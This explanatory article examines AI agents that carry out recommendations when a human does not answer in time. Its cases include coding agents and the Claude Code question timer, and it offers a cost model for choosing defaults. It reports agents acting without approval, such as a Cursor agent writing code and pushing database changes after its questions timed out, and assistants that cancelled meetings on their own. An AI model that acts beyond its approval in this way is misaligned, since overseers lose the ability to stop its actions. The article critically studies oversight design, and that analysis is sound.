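# Provisional action by default: AI systems that carry out unconfirmed recommendations and leave review for later

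## What does it mean for a system to act when nobody answers?

In provisional action by default, an automated system recommends an action and gives a human supervisor a set time to approve or refuse it. If nobody answers in that time, the system carries out the action anyway, and a person later checks the result and can keep or undo it. Engineers have discussed such arrangements since the 1970s, at first for undersea vehicles and aircraft. They now also come up for AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan tasks and carry them out with software tools.

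Suppose such an agent monitors an online shop's servers. At 2:10 a.m. it detects a flood of failed logins from one range of network addresses. It messages the on-call engineer, proposing to block the whole range, with a yes button and a no button. After five minutes without an answer, the agent blocks the range. At 9 a.m. an engineer reads the log, finds that the range also includes ordinary customers, and lifts the block.

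### The sequence and its choices

The sequence starts with a recommendation, and the designer has to decide which recommendations the system may carry out without confirmation. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way of sorting them, in which fixed rules forbid some actions, allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person. The sorting depends on whether the action can be undone and how much damage it would do if wrong. Provisional action needs a further class for actions that are important enough to notify someone about but safe enough to carry out if nobody replies.

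The system then sends the engineer a notice, and its wording matters because the engineer will probably read it half asleep. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools, requires an approval request to show the harness's own reason for the warning before the agent's account. That seems right, since the agent's judgment is in question. The catalogue also compares two ways of matching answers to requests. If the software keeps a single slot for "the current request", an answer can be applied to a request the person never saw. Giving every request its own number prevents this. The mistake is more serious where silence leads to action, because a "no" applied to the wrong request leaves the intended one unanswered, and the system acts on it when the time runs out.

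The response window is the time the person has to answer. A designer must set its length and its starting point, which could be when the system sends the message, when the message reaches the phone or when the engineer opens it. In *Automation as alien*, an article for pilots and air traffic controllers, Sheridan (2014) thought automation should take over where a person must act within a well-defined time, if only to give the person time to recover. He left open whether designers can define such situations well enough and how long the automation should wait before it takes control.

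When the window closes, the timeout default takes effect. The system can act, skip the step and continue the task, cancel the task, or pass the request to someone else. Designers can combine these, for instance by having the system ask a second engineer before it acts. A sequence counts as provisional action by default only if it ends with the system acting on a request that nobody answered.

Conditions may change between the agent's request and its action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for connecting agents to company software, stores the complete proposed call when the request goes out, including its parameters and risk assessment, and runs exactly that call after approval. The same precaution would work after a timeout, ensuring that the agent blocks the addresses named in the message. But the attack may have ended by 2:15, so a careful designer would also have the system check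 that its reason for acting still holds.

Somebody has to decide who reviews the action afterwards, by when, and with what powers. Sam B.'s rough test, in *Human intervention and review*, a help page for a commercial agent product, is whether catching the mistake within 24 hours would be soon enough. The answer depends on the undo deadline, the last moment at which someone can still reverse the action without too much effort or loss. In the online shop, lifting the block restores access at once, but it does not bring back the orders that customers abandoned overnight, before the engineer got to her desk.

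The sequence ends when a reviewer confirms or reverses the action. If no reviewer ever does, the system needs a second default, just as it needed one when nobody answered the recommendation. Without it, the block stays in place. An expiry rule would lift the block after, say, 24 hours unless a reviewer had confirmed it.

### Between approval and autonomy

The best-known scale for dividing a decision between a person and a computer comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines. It has ten levels. The middle column below paraphrases the simplified version that *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces. The right-hand column adds what happens at each level if the person does nothing.

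| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports it | The computer has already acted |
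| 8 | Acts, and reports it on request | The computer has already acted |
| 9 | Acts, and reports it if it sees fit | The computer has already acted |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | The computer has already acted |

Provisional action by default starts at level 6. Level 5 is an approval gate, where nothing happens until a person says yes. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), which proposes a control layer for company AI systems, describes such a gate. Approval lets the operation continue, rejection ends it, and a timeout either ends it or holds it, so the system never acts because nobody answered. The paper's examples of operations that need approval include permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process.

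A gate also doesn't have to stop all of an agent's work, which weakens one of the more obvious arguments for acting on silence. *Agent-First Tool API* describes a design in which only the gated action waits. The agent can work on other tasks or tell the user that a decision is pending, and it resumes the suspended work when the answer arrives. The remaining drawback of waiting is the delay to that one action.

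Under full autonomy, on the other side, the system makes no request and nobody has a window in which to object. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes this as a human out of the loop, where the agent observes and acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. A later review does not by itself turn autonomy into provisional action by default. In the "supervised autonomy" mode described in the help page by Sam B., the agent acts immediately and a reviewer sees its decisions within a set period. This is level 7 with a review added, since the agent never makes a request that someone could leave unanswered.

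According to Inagaki, the human keeps final authority up to level 5. From level 6, a system violates the principle of human-centred automation, which reserves that authority for a person. But he doubts that the principle should always hold, and gives the example of a ground-collision system for combat aircraft, which he places at level 6. The system gives the pilot a "pull-up" warning, does not intervene if the pilot manoeuvres hard, and takes control if the pilot does not respond. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human-factors design standard, is stricter where uncertainty and risk are high, advising designers to go no further than suggesting a preferred option. This rules out a veto window and, read literally, even execution on approval.

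The same boundary appears in the debate on weapons. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) reduces the scale to five levels. At one level a person must approve the target a program has selected, and at the next the person has limited time to veto it.

The scale has well-known defects. Canellas and Haga (2020) cite Sheridan's own later remark that he never intended it as "a prescription for designing automation". *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects that a single line from human control to computer autonomy makes every gain in one look like a loss in the other, when a design might aim for a high degree of both. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), finds an important level missing between 6 and 7 and adds a level 6.5. The scale also has a gap for provisional action, because levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer tells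 the person after the fact, and no level depends on whether a person reviewing the action later can still reverse it.

### From gate to switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 differs in kind from the other steps on the scale because it changes the human's causal role. At level 5 the process cannot produce its result without a person, whereas at level 6 it can, though she can still divert it.

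They use this to define two overused terms more precisely. A person is a *human-in-the-loop* of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective result without that person's contribution. A person is a *human-on-the-loop* if the process, left alone, always produces its result, but the person can step in and prevent, change or override it. The test is what would happen in the person's absence, regardless of how closely she watches or how senior she is. By this test the engineer on call is on the loop, even though the message on her phone has a yes button that looks just like the one on an approval gate. The block happens even if she doesn't respond, and pressing the button may only bring it forward by a few minutes.

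An approval gate and a veto window still differ when nobody answers, even if people usually approve requests carelessly. If the engineer is asleep, the gate blocks the action and the veto window lets it through. When people do answer, the difference may be smaller in practice than on paper. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who face too many requests approve them by reflex. Baum and Laux largely accept this point. They say that a person who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but does not oversee anything. They reserve the word "overseer" for someone whom an organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and who can step in and substantially reduce its risks. A well-prepared person who can only stop actions can therefore protect better than a careless one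 who must approve them.

The timing of a correction also matters. Baum and Laux call a correction *synchronous* if it can stop or change a decision before it takes effect. *Asynchronous* correction comes later, through daily logs or weekly audits. The reviewer adjusts a setting or has the model retrained to change the system's future behaviour, but the decision already made stands. If a system holds its decisions overnight and releases them after a morning review, the review is still synchronous despite the delay, because the decisions have not yet taken effect.

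The five-minute window in the online shop is synchronous. The review at nine is harder to classify. The block had been in force for almost seven hours, so the review looks asynchronous, and it would be if the engineer only made the agent less quick to block whole ranges in future. But she also lifts the block, which corrects only this decision. One could treat the reversal as a new decision that ends the effects of the old one, or draw the boundaries of the process differently. Baum and Laux grant that the classification depends on where one draws them. An expiry rule restores, after the action, the approval requirement that the veto window removed. The engineer is on the loop for the start of the block, which needed nothing from her, and in the loop for keeping it past the first day, which needs her approval.

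### What silence can mean

The system acts at 2:15 because it has received no answer. The engineer may have read the message, agreed with it and gone back to sleep. She may also have slept through it, been busy with six other alarms, or never received it because it got stuck on a mail server. She judged the proposal only in the first case, but the log looks the same in all of them.

When nobody answers, a designer should especially suspect overload, because it tends to occur when people need help. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse, who observed in 1988 that people have the least attention to spare for an automated aid when they most need it. If that is right, unanswered requests will cluster in the worst hours, and a designer should not read them as a sign that all is well.

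Software can also record a human decision that nobody made. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a request that is still open when the program restarts. The closing process answers it with "cancel", which the system later treats as a human refusal. For a stopped run, the catalogue recommends withdrawing every open request and telling the model explicitly that nobody refused. It also notes that a timeout which ends in denial still "answers for the person". Neither a default that blocks nor one that acts is a human decision, though the harm from a wrong default can differ greatly between the two.

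Baum and Laux hold that an engineer who watches closely and deliberately lets an action pass makes no causal difference to that result, which would have happened without her. Her restraint still has value, since she would have stopped a bad action. Whether it also makes her answerable is a separate question. From a timeout alone, though, the system cannot tell whether she chose to let the action pass or was absent.

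A hypothetical example shows how little evidence silence may provide. Suppose 10 of an agent's 100 proposals are wrong. The engineer reads half of the proposals in time, including half of the wrong ones, and recognises 8 in 10 of the wrong ones she reads. If she presses "no" when she objects and otherwise does nothing, she stops 4 of the 5 wrong proposals she reads. The other 96 go through on silence, and 6 of them, about 6 percent, are wrong. If she also presses "yes" whenever she is content, the only unanswered proposals are the 50 she never read. Of these, 5 are wrong, which is the same 10 percent rate as among all the proposals, so silence gives no information about whether a proposal is right. Pressing "yes" consistently makes her approvals more trustworthy but her silence less so, and this difference is lost if a log records both as "approved".

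### Three terms for a missing check

Engineers call a system *fail-closed* if it blocks an action when a check is missing or fails, and *fail-open* if it allows the action. A *fail-safe* system moves to whichever state does least harm when something fails, which may mean acting or stopping.

Provisional action by default fails open with respect to the human answer. "Open" and "closed" refer to whether the proposal goes ahead without an answer, so the agent at the online shop fails open even though it shuts people out. Whether failing open is also fail-safe depends on the case. If a jet is heading for the ground and its pilot does not respond, pulling up is very likely the least harmful option left. For the shop, it depends on who was using those addresses, which nobody had checked at 2:15.

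## Where do systems already act this way?

The clearest cases are coding agents, which write and change software on a user's instructions. Several of them propose a plan or ask a question, wait for seconds or minutes, and go ahead if the user doesn't reply. At least one platform for industrial agents has the same default, and the action there may be changing a factory's settings.

### Plans that start without approval

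Google's coding agent, Jules, draws up a plan before it writes any code. The user can open each step, ask for changes and press a button to approve the plan. If she navigates away, Jules eventually approves the plan on a timer, so she has "no need to babysit", according to Google's help page *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. The page doesn't give the timer's length, so a user who leaves can't know whether Jules will have started coding by the time she returns.

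By this stage Jules has copied the user's code repository into a virtual machine. Starting a bad plan without the user's reply therefore mostly wastes time, as long as she checks the result before using it.

Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, has a much shorter window. By default it waits thirty seconds for feedback and then proceeds with its plan, according to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*. Users can change this in the settings, or, when the task is complex, press "Wait for my approval" so that Devin proceeds only after they approve the plan. Thirty seconds is hardly enough to read a detailed plan, especially since Cognition encourages users to follow the plan's references into the code. The window probably serves people who are already watching and can press the button to get more time.

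It is unclear whether Devin still works like this. Cognition said in *Devin 2.1* (May 2025) that Devin would wait for approval when it was unsure about its plan and otherwise proceed, taking feedback as it worked, and that the setting for automatic starts would be phased out. Yet in July 2026 Cognition's documentation still described the thirty-second timer and directed users to the setting. Because the documentation is more recent, it suggests that the timer remains, but Cognition may have neglected to update the page. Under either rule, Devin waits if the user tells it to.

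If the 2.1 rule does hold, the agent's confidence decides whether the user has a say before work starts. Cognition reports that tasks with the highest confidence rating were twice as likely as those with the lowest to end in a merged pull request (changes accepted into the project's main code), so the ratings have some predictive value. But Cognition gave only the ratio. If the merge rates were 20 and 40 percent, for example, most of the tasks with the highest rating still would not have led to a merge.

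Pull requests also provide the best argument for letting an agent start its plan if nobody replies before a timer runs out. Where a team requires a person to approve changes before they are merged, an unanswered plan can only lead to a draft until someone approves it. The argument is weaker for an agent that also runs commands on live systems while it works.

### The Claude Code timer

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a tool called AskUserQuestion that it uses to ask the user multiple-choice questions during a task. Until July 2026, the agent waited indefinitely for an answer. Anthropic describes the same behaviour in its guide for developers who build Claude Code into their own software, where a question pauses the work until the application returns a response.

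Version 2.1.198, released on 1 July 2026, changed this for ordinary users. The developer Olaf Alders compared the program's code across versions and published an analysis of the change on 17 July. nocode.tech's opinion article *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) summarises his findings. If the user did not respond to a question within 60 seconds, the tool sent the model a message that she might be away from the keyboard and that it should "proceed using your best judgment". A countdown appeared only for the last 20 seconds. If she had answered only part of a longer question, the tool submitted that part and the model guessed the rest.

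The article's headline is misleading. As the article later explains, Claude Code did not approve its own actions, because the timer never applied to permission prompts, in which the user allows a particular command or edit, or to the approval of plans. But the article makes a fair point about users who had switched permission prompts off or allowed certain commands in advance, as people who automate a coding agent often do. For them, a question was the last point at which the agent stopped for input. If it asked whether to deploy to the test servers or the live ones, the timer let the model choose, and no permission prompt followed.

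Anthropic did not announce the timer. Its official release notes, *v2.1.198*, list 33 changes, none of which concerns answering questions automatically. But Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), a page on a site that tracks software releases, recorded new variables in the package for "AFK" (away from keyboard) countdowns and timeouts.

Anthropic did announce two changes that day that dealt with the same problem of agents stuck waiting, and neither requires the model to guess what the user would have said. Background agents could now trigger a notification when they needed input, which gives an absent user a chance to answer. They would also open a draft pull request when they finished their work, instead of stopping to ask as they had before. The second change removes the question, but the agent's work stays a draft until somebody accepts it.

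On 2 July a user, Aleksey Nogin, reported the timer as issue 73125 on the code-hosting site GitHub. By nocode.tech's count, the report drew 384 approving reactions and 143 comments. Within an hour someone had posted a workaround, an undocumented variable that controlled the timeout. Anthropic still did not mention the timer in the notes for the next version, 2.1.199. About two days after the report, it reversed the default in version 2.1.200, writing in the release notes that questions would "no longer auto-continue by default" and that users could opt into a timeout.

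Thariq, the Anthropic engineer who built the question tool, said in a Hacker News discussion of Alders's post that he had made the change himself. He explained that users had told him questions were unexpectedly blocking long jobs, and that feedback on the timer inside the company was good. He agreed that the change should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog. He wrote that he had not really intended the tool as a safety gate, but that it had become one for some users.

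Alders replied that he understood the motive. He had once left an agent on what he hoped would be an hours-long job and returned to find that it had stopped early on with a question. The timer's author and its best-informed critic therefore agreed that waiting was a real problem, but disagreed about who should choose the default and whether users should be told about it. The good internal feedback is weak evidence on those questions because, as one commenter pointed out to Thariq, people outside Anthropic are less likely to be equipped for long unsupervised runs.

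Another commenter said the agent moved on while he was still at his computer, looking up the answer to its question in the product documentation on a second monitor. The timer measured whether anyone was touching the dialog, so a user who spent a minute researching an answer was more likely to be timed out than one who clicked the first option without reading it.

Some users in the thread liked the new default. One thought the models were good enough to pick an option and have the user correct them later, and said this made it easier to run many agents at once. Commenters disagreed about how much a user could correct. One warned that Claude Code does not save a recoverable version of the project before it stops for an answer, so a wrong guess could overwrite work. Another had once deleted the wrong repository and rebuilt the lost work from the agent's chat history. That method can recover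 text files, but it doesn't help if the agent was managing a remote server, which a third commenter gave as an example of work that can't be undone.

The most useful suggestion in the thread was that the tool should not apply the same timeout to requests for authorisation, requests for missing information and questions of taste. If the user does not say which of two layouts she prefers, a guess does little harm. If the agent guesses which database holds the customer records, it could work on the wrong one for hours, and it should never guess whether it may delete those records.

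The timer still exists as an option, which Tsukuboshi described on 5 July 2026 in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. Users can choose 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes or "never", which is the default. Claude Code reads the value only from a user's personal settings, so a project's shared configuration cannot switch the timer on for everyone who works on the project.

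According to Tsukuboshi, the agent proceeds with whichever option is selected in the dialog when time runs out. Alders, however, found an instruction to use "best judgment". If Tsukuboshi is right, the result may depend on where the cursor happened to be.

A new default also takes time to reach people. On 9 July, the blog post *make claude code wait for your answer again* (2026) still described the 60-second timer as the normal behaviour and explained how to turn it off. Its author may have been running an older version, since the fix helped only people who had updated.

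In November Anthropic stopped programs that run Claude Code and answer its questions from returning an answer with the undocumented timeout field set, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). A few days earlier, also in November, it had added an optional setting that makes Claude Code immediately deny any command that would have to wait for permission and carry on with the rest of the task. Like the timer, this setting keeps an overnight job moving, but the agent does nothing that the user would have had to approve.

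### A deadline set by the agent, and one set by accident

When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks the user a question, the model can attach a field called autoResolutionMs to it. The program that displays the question may then settle it after that many milliseconds. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* (Mercer, 2026), a guide written under a pen name by the developer-tools team at the tool vendor Aident, describes this mechanism. The guide deals with a 60-second countdown in Codex's planning mode, after which Codex selects an answer. At the end of July 2026, users were still asking OpenAI for a setting to disable the countdown.

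Setting the deadline for each question separately could improve on Claude Code's uniform 60 seconds if the model had the judgment to put timers on trivial questions and leave them off serious ones. But the model asks because its own judgment was not enough, and the same model then decides whether the person has to answer. Mercer suggests a standing instruction never to set the timer field, and reports that this works for only some users. The guide's firmer fix is a small script that deletes the field before the question reaches the screen.

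The agent built into the code editor Cursor has acted without answers to its questions, at least partly because of a fault. Early in 2026, a user described a case on the company's forum in a post titled *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*. The agent had asked questions in a planning mode. When they timed out, it built what it had planned and tried to push changes to a database. A Cursor employee called this a known issue. The only workaround offered was to answer before the timeout.

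A more systematic report followed in April. In *`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, Baillie (2026) had the agent ask questions in four formats, ran each format twice, and left all eight unanswered. Every time, the agent eventually received the sentence "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have", after waits ranging from 18 minutes to 3 hours 17 minutes. On an earlier night the wait had been about 44 seconds. The format made no consistent difference. On one occasion the message went out while he was typing his answers, and the agent never received them.

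Cursor's staff confirmed the bug and explained that the connection between the editor and the company's servers dropped when it sat idle for too long, which closed the pending question with an empty result. The software then turned the empty result into the message that the user had skipped the questions. As in the example from *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, the software recorded a human decision that nobody had made, but here the false record allowed the agent to continue. A deliberate skip produced exactly the same message, so the agent had good reason to continue and no way to detect the error.

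As a workaround, Baillie wrote a rule requiring his agent to note the time before and after each question, disregard any skip, ask again in an ordinary message and end its turn. This makes the agent wait for the user's reply again, but it also ignores her when she skips a question deliberately.

The fix took a while. In June, another user complained in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* (2026) that half-typed answers vanished at the timeout and that the question panel stayed on screen but no longer worked. An employee replied that Cursor had removed the automatic skip in recent builds. The user tested three situations on his build, including one with text already typed and one with an option already selected, and the agent moved on in all three. The employee's wording suggests that Cursor may have had a deliberate timer as well as the connection fault. Staff later told Baillie that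 from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting and the question stays open if the connection drops. They had decided against a separate message for timeouts because the agent should no longer skip questions on its own.

These reports come from people annoyed enough to write, so we can't tell from them how often the problem occurred. But they show that a networking error can turn an approval gate into a veto window. The user couldn't plan for a window that might last 44 seconds or three hours, and the panel on her screen still displayed the prompt to answer after the window had closed.

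### Industrial agents and the choice of a default

HiveMQ, a company that makes software for moving data between industrial machines, also lets customers run agents on that data. In HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a documentation page, the company sorts an agent's actions into three lanes:

- In the Autonomous lane, the agent acts at once. HiveMQ recommends it for low-risk actions such as logging readings.
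- In the Supervised lane, the agent asks a person and waits. If nobody responds, it applies a timeout default. This lane is for reversible changes, such as adjusting the threshold for an alert.
- In the Controlled lane, the agent acts only after a person explicitly approves. HiveMQ puts deleting records and stopping a production line here.

A new agent asks for no approval until someone configures it. The designer can choose a lane for the whole agent, for one stage of its work or for a single action, and the most specific setting applies. The designer can also set a confidence threshold. If the threshold on the Autonomous lane is 0.95, an agent with a confidence of 0.90 has to move to a stricter lane. The threshold works only for agents that reason with a language model, because rule-based agents produce no confidence value.

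When a request times out, the agent can continue "as if a person approved it", skip the action for now, or cancel it. It looks first for a setting on the action, then on the lane, then on the agent as a whole. If it finds none, it waits five minutes and continues, a built-in default that customers cannot change. An agent that a designer puts under supervision without configuring timeouts will therefore act provisionally by default.

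Actions in the Controlled lane may also go ahead without approval, although HiveMQ says the agent never acts there without explicit approval. The agent-wide fallback covers all lanes and is initially set to "continue", and HiveMQ separately tells designers to set Controlled actions to "reject". If a designer forgets, the order of settings implies that the action continues, while the lane's description implies that it does not, so it would be unwise to rely on the lane's name. For an action with its own feedback request, HiveMQ says the timeout default determines the lane: "continue" makes the action Supervised and "reject" makes it Controlled.

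The sample message that HiveMQ supplies for the Supervised lane is also misleading. It includes the words "I adjusted the threshold", a question about whether this was appropriate, and several buttons, one of which offers to revert the change. But by HiveMQ's own description, the agent has not changed anything yet and is waiting for a reply. An operator who reads the message in the third minute would conclude that the change is already in force and that her objection can wait, although she has only two minutes left to prevent it.

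HiveMQ defines "reversible" more carefully. An action qualifies only if someone can restore the previous state without a second operation or lasting consequences. The designer should also ask whether anything outside the platform will act on the result before the action is undone. An email to a customer or a command to a production line fails this test, however minor it seems.

HiveMQ's advice on night shifts is harder to defend. It notes that requests may expire before anyone sees them, and sensibly suggests alerting someone on call or running the agent only in staffed hours. But it also suggests a short timeout followed by "continue" for actions that tolerate an unapproved run. If nobody is there to answer, a short timeout gives no more protection than no timeout, and it would be more honest to call the action autonomous. In one place HiveMQ offers timing out and continuing as a remedy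 for the Controlled lane, which would remove the only thing that distinguishes that lane.

By contrast, Agno, a toolkit for building agent workflows, waits for approval by default. According to Agno's *Timeout*, a request for approval has no deadline unless the developer sets one. If she sets only a deadline, the workflow cancels when it passes. For silence to count as approval, she must also choose approval as the result when the deadline passes. Agno recommends this where the risk is low and delay would cause problems.

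The two companies offer nearly the same three outcomes but differ in what happens if a designer overlooks the setting. A HiveMQ agent may then act on requests that nobody answered, while an Agno agent waits indefinitely or stops. HiveMQ gives no reason for its choice. One may be that its agents run in repeated cycles, and the company warns that requests pile up if the timeout is longer than the interval between cycles. Agno's default also has a drawback, since cancelling ends the whole workflow, while HiveMQ's "reject" cancels a single action.

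Agno's deadlines also work differently from what a user would expect, because no timer runs in the background. The workflow applies the timeout default only when the surrounding program next resumes it. In Agno's own example, a reviewer reads that a draft email about a team lunch "auto-approves in 5 minutes", and the next step sends it. If the program does not resume the workflow for an hour, the approval comes after an hour. The delay doesn't matter for a lunch email, but with a different email, the reviewer might assume after five minutes that it had been sent and it was too late to object.

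### The cases side by side

The entries in the last column hold only if someone notices the action in time. The entry for coding agents also depends heavily on whether the agent has access to anything besides code.

| System and request | Response window | If nobody answers | What the user learns | What she can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jules: plan | A timer of unstated length, if the user leaves | Approves the plan and starts coding | The help page mentions the timer | Code written in a cloned copy |
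| Devin: plan | 30 seconds, according to the documentation | Proceeds with the plan | The documentation gives the time and the setting | Code not yet merged |
| Claude Code 2.1.198: question | 60 seconds | The model uses its own judgment | A countdown for the last 20 seconds, nothing in the release notes | Edits to saved files, but not every effect on other systems |
| Claude Code from 2.1.200: question | None, unless the user chooses one | Waits | The release notes and a menu option | Nothing to reverse while it waits |
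| Codex: question | Optional, with reports of 60 seconds | Selects an answer | A countdown | As for Claude Code 2.1.198 |
| Cursor before 3.10: question | From 44 seconds to over 3 hours | Continues as if the user had skipped | The panel stays open after the agent has moved on | Edits to saved files, but perhaps not database changes |
| HiveMQ, Supervised lane: action | 5 minutes, unless the designer changes it | Acts, unless the designer chooses otherwise | A banner on the agent's page and an optional notification | Most actions, if the designer follows HiveMQ's advice |
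| Agno: workflow step | None, unless the developer sets one | Waits, or cancels the workflow once a deadline has passed | A deadline that the developer can display | Nothing to reverse, unless the developer chose approval |

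## When does acting on silence cost less than waiting, and how long should the system wait?

Designers let a system act on silence for four main reasons, each of which depends on an assumption that can fail: delay does harm, reviewers are few or asleep, people would approve most recommendations anyway, and an unread message shouldn't hold up a whole job.

### Why not simply wait?

The harm from delay is easy to see when other people are waiting. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe the Electric Elves, software assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group at the University of Southern California. At first, an assistant that asked its user whether she would make it to a meeting waited indefinitely for her answer, while her colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The developers then limited the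 wait to five minutes, after which the assistant decided for itself. This worked better, but after one timeout an assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting, and after another an assistant volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

Acting without confirmation to avoid delay is justified only if a wrong action would do less harm than a late one. That was plausible when the assistant moved a meeting by a few minutes, but much less plausible when it cancelled one.

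The shortage of reviewers is most obvious at night. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a customer who started an agent at 10 p.m., let it run until 5 a.m. and had three pull requests in the morning. The example shows why people don't want an agent to stop at 10:15 and wait for an answer, although it is a vendor's account of a satisfied user, and his agent relied on an automated check of each action rather than a timeout. The case for letting an agent continue holds only if nobody else could have answered and someone will have time to review the work later. A team too busy to answer requests during the day may also be too busy to check what the agent did without an answer.

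Some data support the claim that people would approve anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so the claim may hold for one kind of request and fail for another from the same agent. A high approval rate also doesn't show that the actions were right. In Anthropic's test, most people approved a planted dangerous command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, found that even among those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

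An unread message is a good reason to have a timeout, but it doesn't determine what should happen when the time runs out. Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists approval requests that stall indefinitely as a design mistake. Its remedy is to alert a second reviewer or a manager, or to fall back on something safe, which typically means blocking the action. A stalled job justifies acting on silence only if the agent can do nothing else useful without this particular action.

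### A rule for comparing the costs

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a simple way to decide whether software should act for a user without knowing what she wants. He assigned a value to acting and to not acting, both when she wants the action and when she doesn't. The software should act if the probability that she wants the action is above the point where acting and not acting have equal expected value.

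For an unanswered recommendation with a later review, the comparison needs five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the recommendation is right, given that nobody answered.
- *D* is the loss from holding a right recommendation.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong action that nobody reverses.
- *r* is the chance that the later review catches a wrong action and reverses it.
- *c* is the cost of a reversal, including the harm done before it.

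Acting is cheaper than holding when

(1 − *p*) × [*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *L*] < *p* × *D*

The left side is the expected loss from acting. Acting causes a loss only if the recommendation is wrong, and that loss is small if someone reverses the action and large if nobody does. The right side is the expected loss from waiting, which causes a loss only if the recommendation is right.

Suppose the agent at the online shop recommends blocking a range of addresses, and such recommendations are right 95% of the time. In this invented example, delaying a correct block until morning costs $200, leaving a wrong one in place costs $10,000, and reversing a wrong one costs $300. If the review catches 9 in 10 wrong blocks, acting immediately costs an average of 0.05 × (0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 10,000), or $63.50, while waiting costs an average of 0.95 × 200, or $190.

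| Chance the recommendation is right (*p*) | Chance review reverses a wrong action (*r*) | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | $63.50 | $190 |
| 0.95 | about 0.64 | $190 | $190 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | $257.50 | $190 |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | $190.50 | $170 |

With the same agent at 95 percent accuracy, acting does less harm than holding if the review catches more than about 64 percent of wrong blocks, and more harm if it catches fewer. A team that doesn't know how often its reviewers catch and reverse mistakes can't tell which option is better.

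The rule leaves out the reviewers' time. A team that acts on silence has to check every action, because it doesn't know in advance which ones are wrong. In the first row, acting saves $126.50 per recommendation, so it stops being worthwhile if each check costs more than that. The cost of checking hardly matters when a reviewer only needs five minutes to look at a log, but it could matter when a specialist needs half a day to assess the action.

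The last row of the table shows what happens if a designer treats silence as random. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 950 are right. The engineer quickly approves 695 of the right ones, because they are obvious, and refuses 5 of the wrong ones. That leaves 300 unanswered, of which 45 are wrong. The agent is right 95 percent of the time overall but 85 percent of the time when nobody answers. With these figures, holding is better than acting unless the agent is right more than about 86 percent of the time when nobody answers.

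There are good reasons to expect that unanswered proposals are wrong more often than answered ones. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015), a study of Yahoo Mail users, found that longer messages took longer to answer, at least up to about 200 words. A complicated proposal is likely to need a longer message and more thought, and it may also be more likely to be wrong. The Claude Code user who was timed out while he looked up the answer also needed more time than the system allowed. But if people reliably object to bad proposals, the unanswered ones can be wrong less often.

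A team can estimate how often its unanswered recommendations are right by having someone assess a random sample of them. The log of approvals can't replace this sample. The sample has to be fairly large. If 45 of 50 sampled recommendations turn out to be right, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 80 to 97 percent, a range that includes the tipping point of 86 percent.

Anthropic's figure for rejected plans allows a rough estimate of when a coding agent should start work on an unanswered plan. Suppose 61 percent of unanswered plans are right, as with answered ones, and the user always notices a wrong plan before she merges the code. Starting without an answer then saves money on average only if a delay costs more than 0.39/0.61, or nearly two-thirds, of what it costs to throw away the work on a wrong plan. The delay probably costs that much if the user goes to bed after setting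 the task, but not if she will be back from lunch in ten minutes. Some users may reject a plan only to adjust a detail, in which case the threshold is lower.

Horvitz's own system, LookOut, had a different timeout default. It read a user's email, estimated whether she wanted to schedule a meeting, and then acted, asked or did nothing. If it asked and she didn't answer, it apologised and disappeared without acting. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler who notices when someone is too busy to reply. Opening a calendar a few seconds late does almost no harm, so acting on silence would have had little benefit.

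### How long should the window be?

A longer window collects more answers but delays the actions for which no answer comes. Suppose response times follow an exponential distribution with a median of 20 minutes, so that at any point, half of the people who haven't answered will do so within the next 20 minutes.

| Response window | Requests answered in time | Average delay per request |
|---|---|---|
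| 5 minutes | 16% | 4.6 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 50% | 14.4 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 87.5% | 25.2 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 98.4% | 28.4 minutes |

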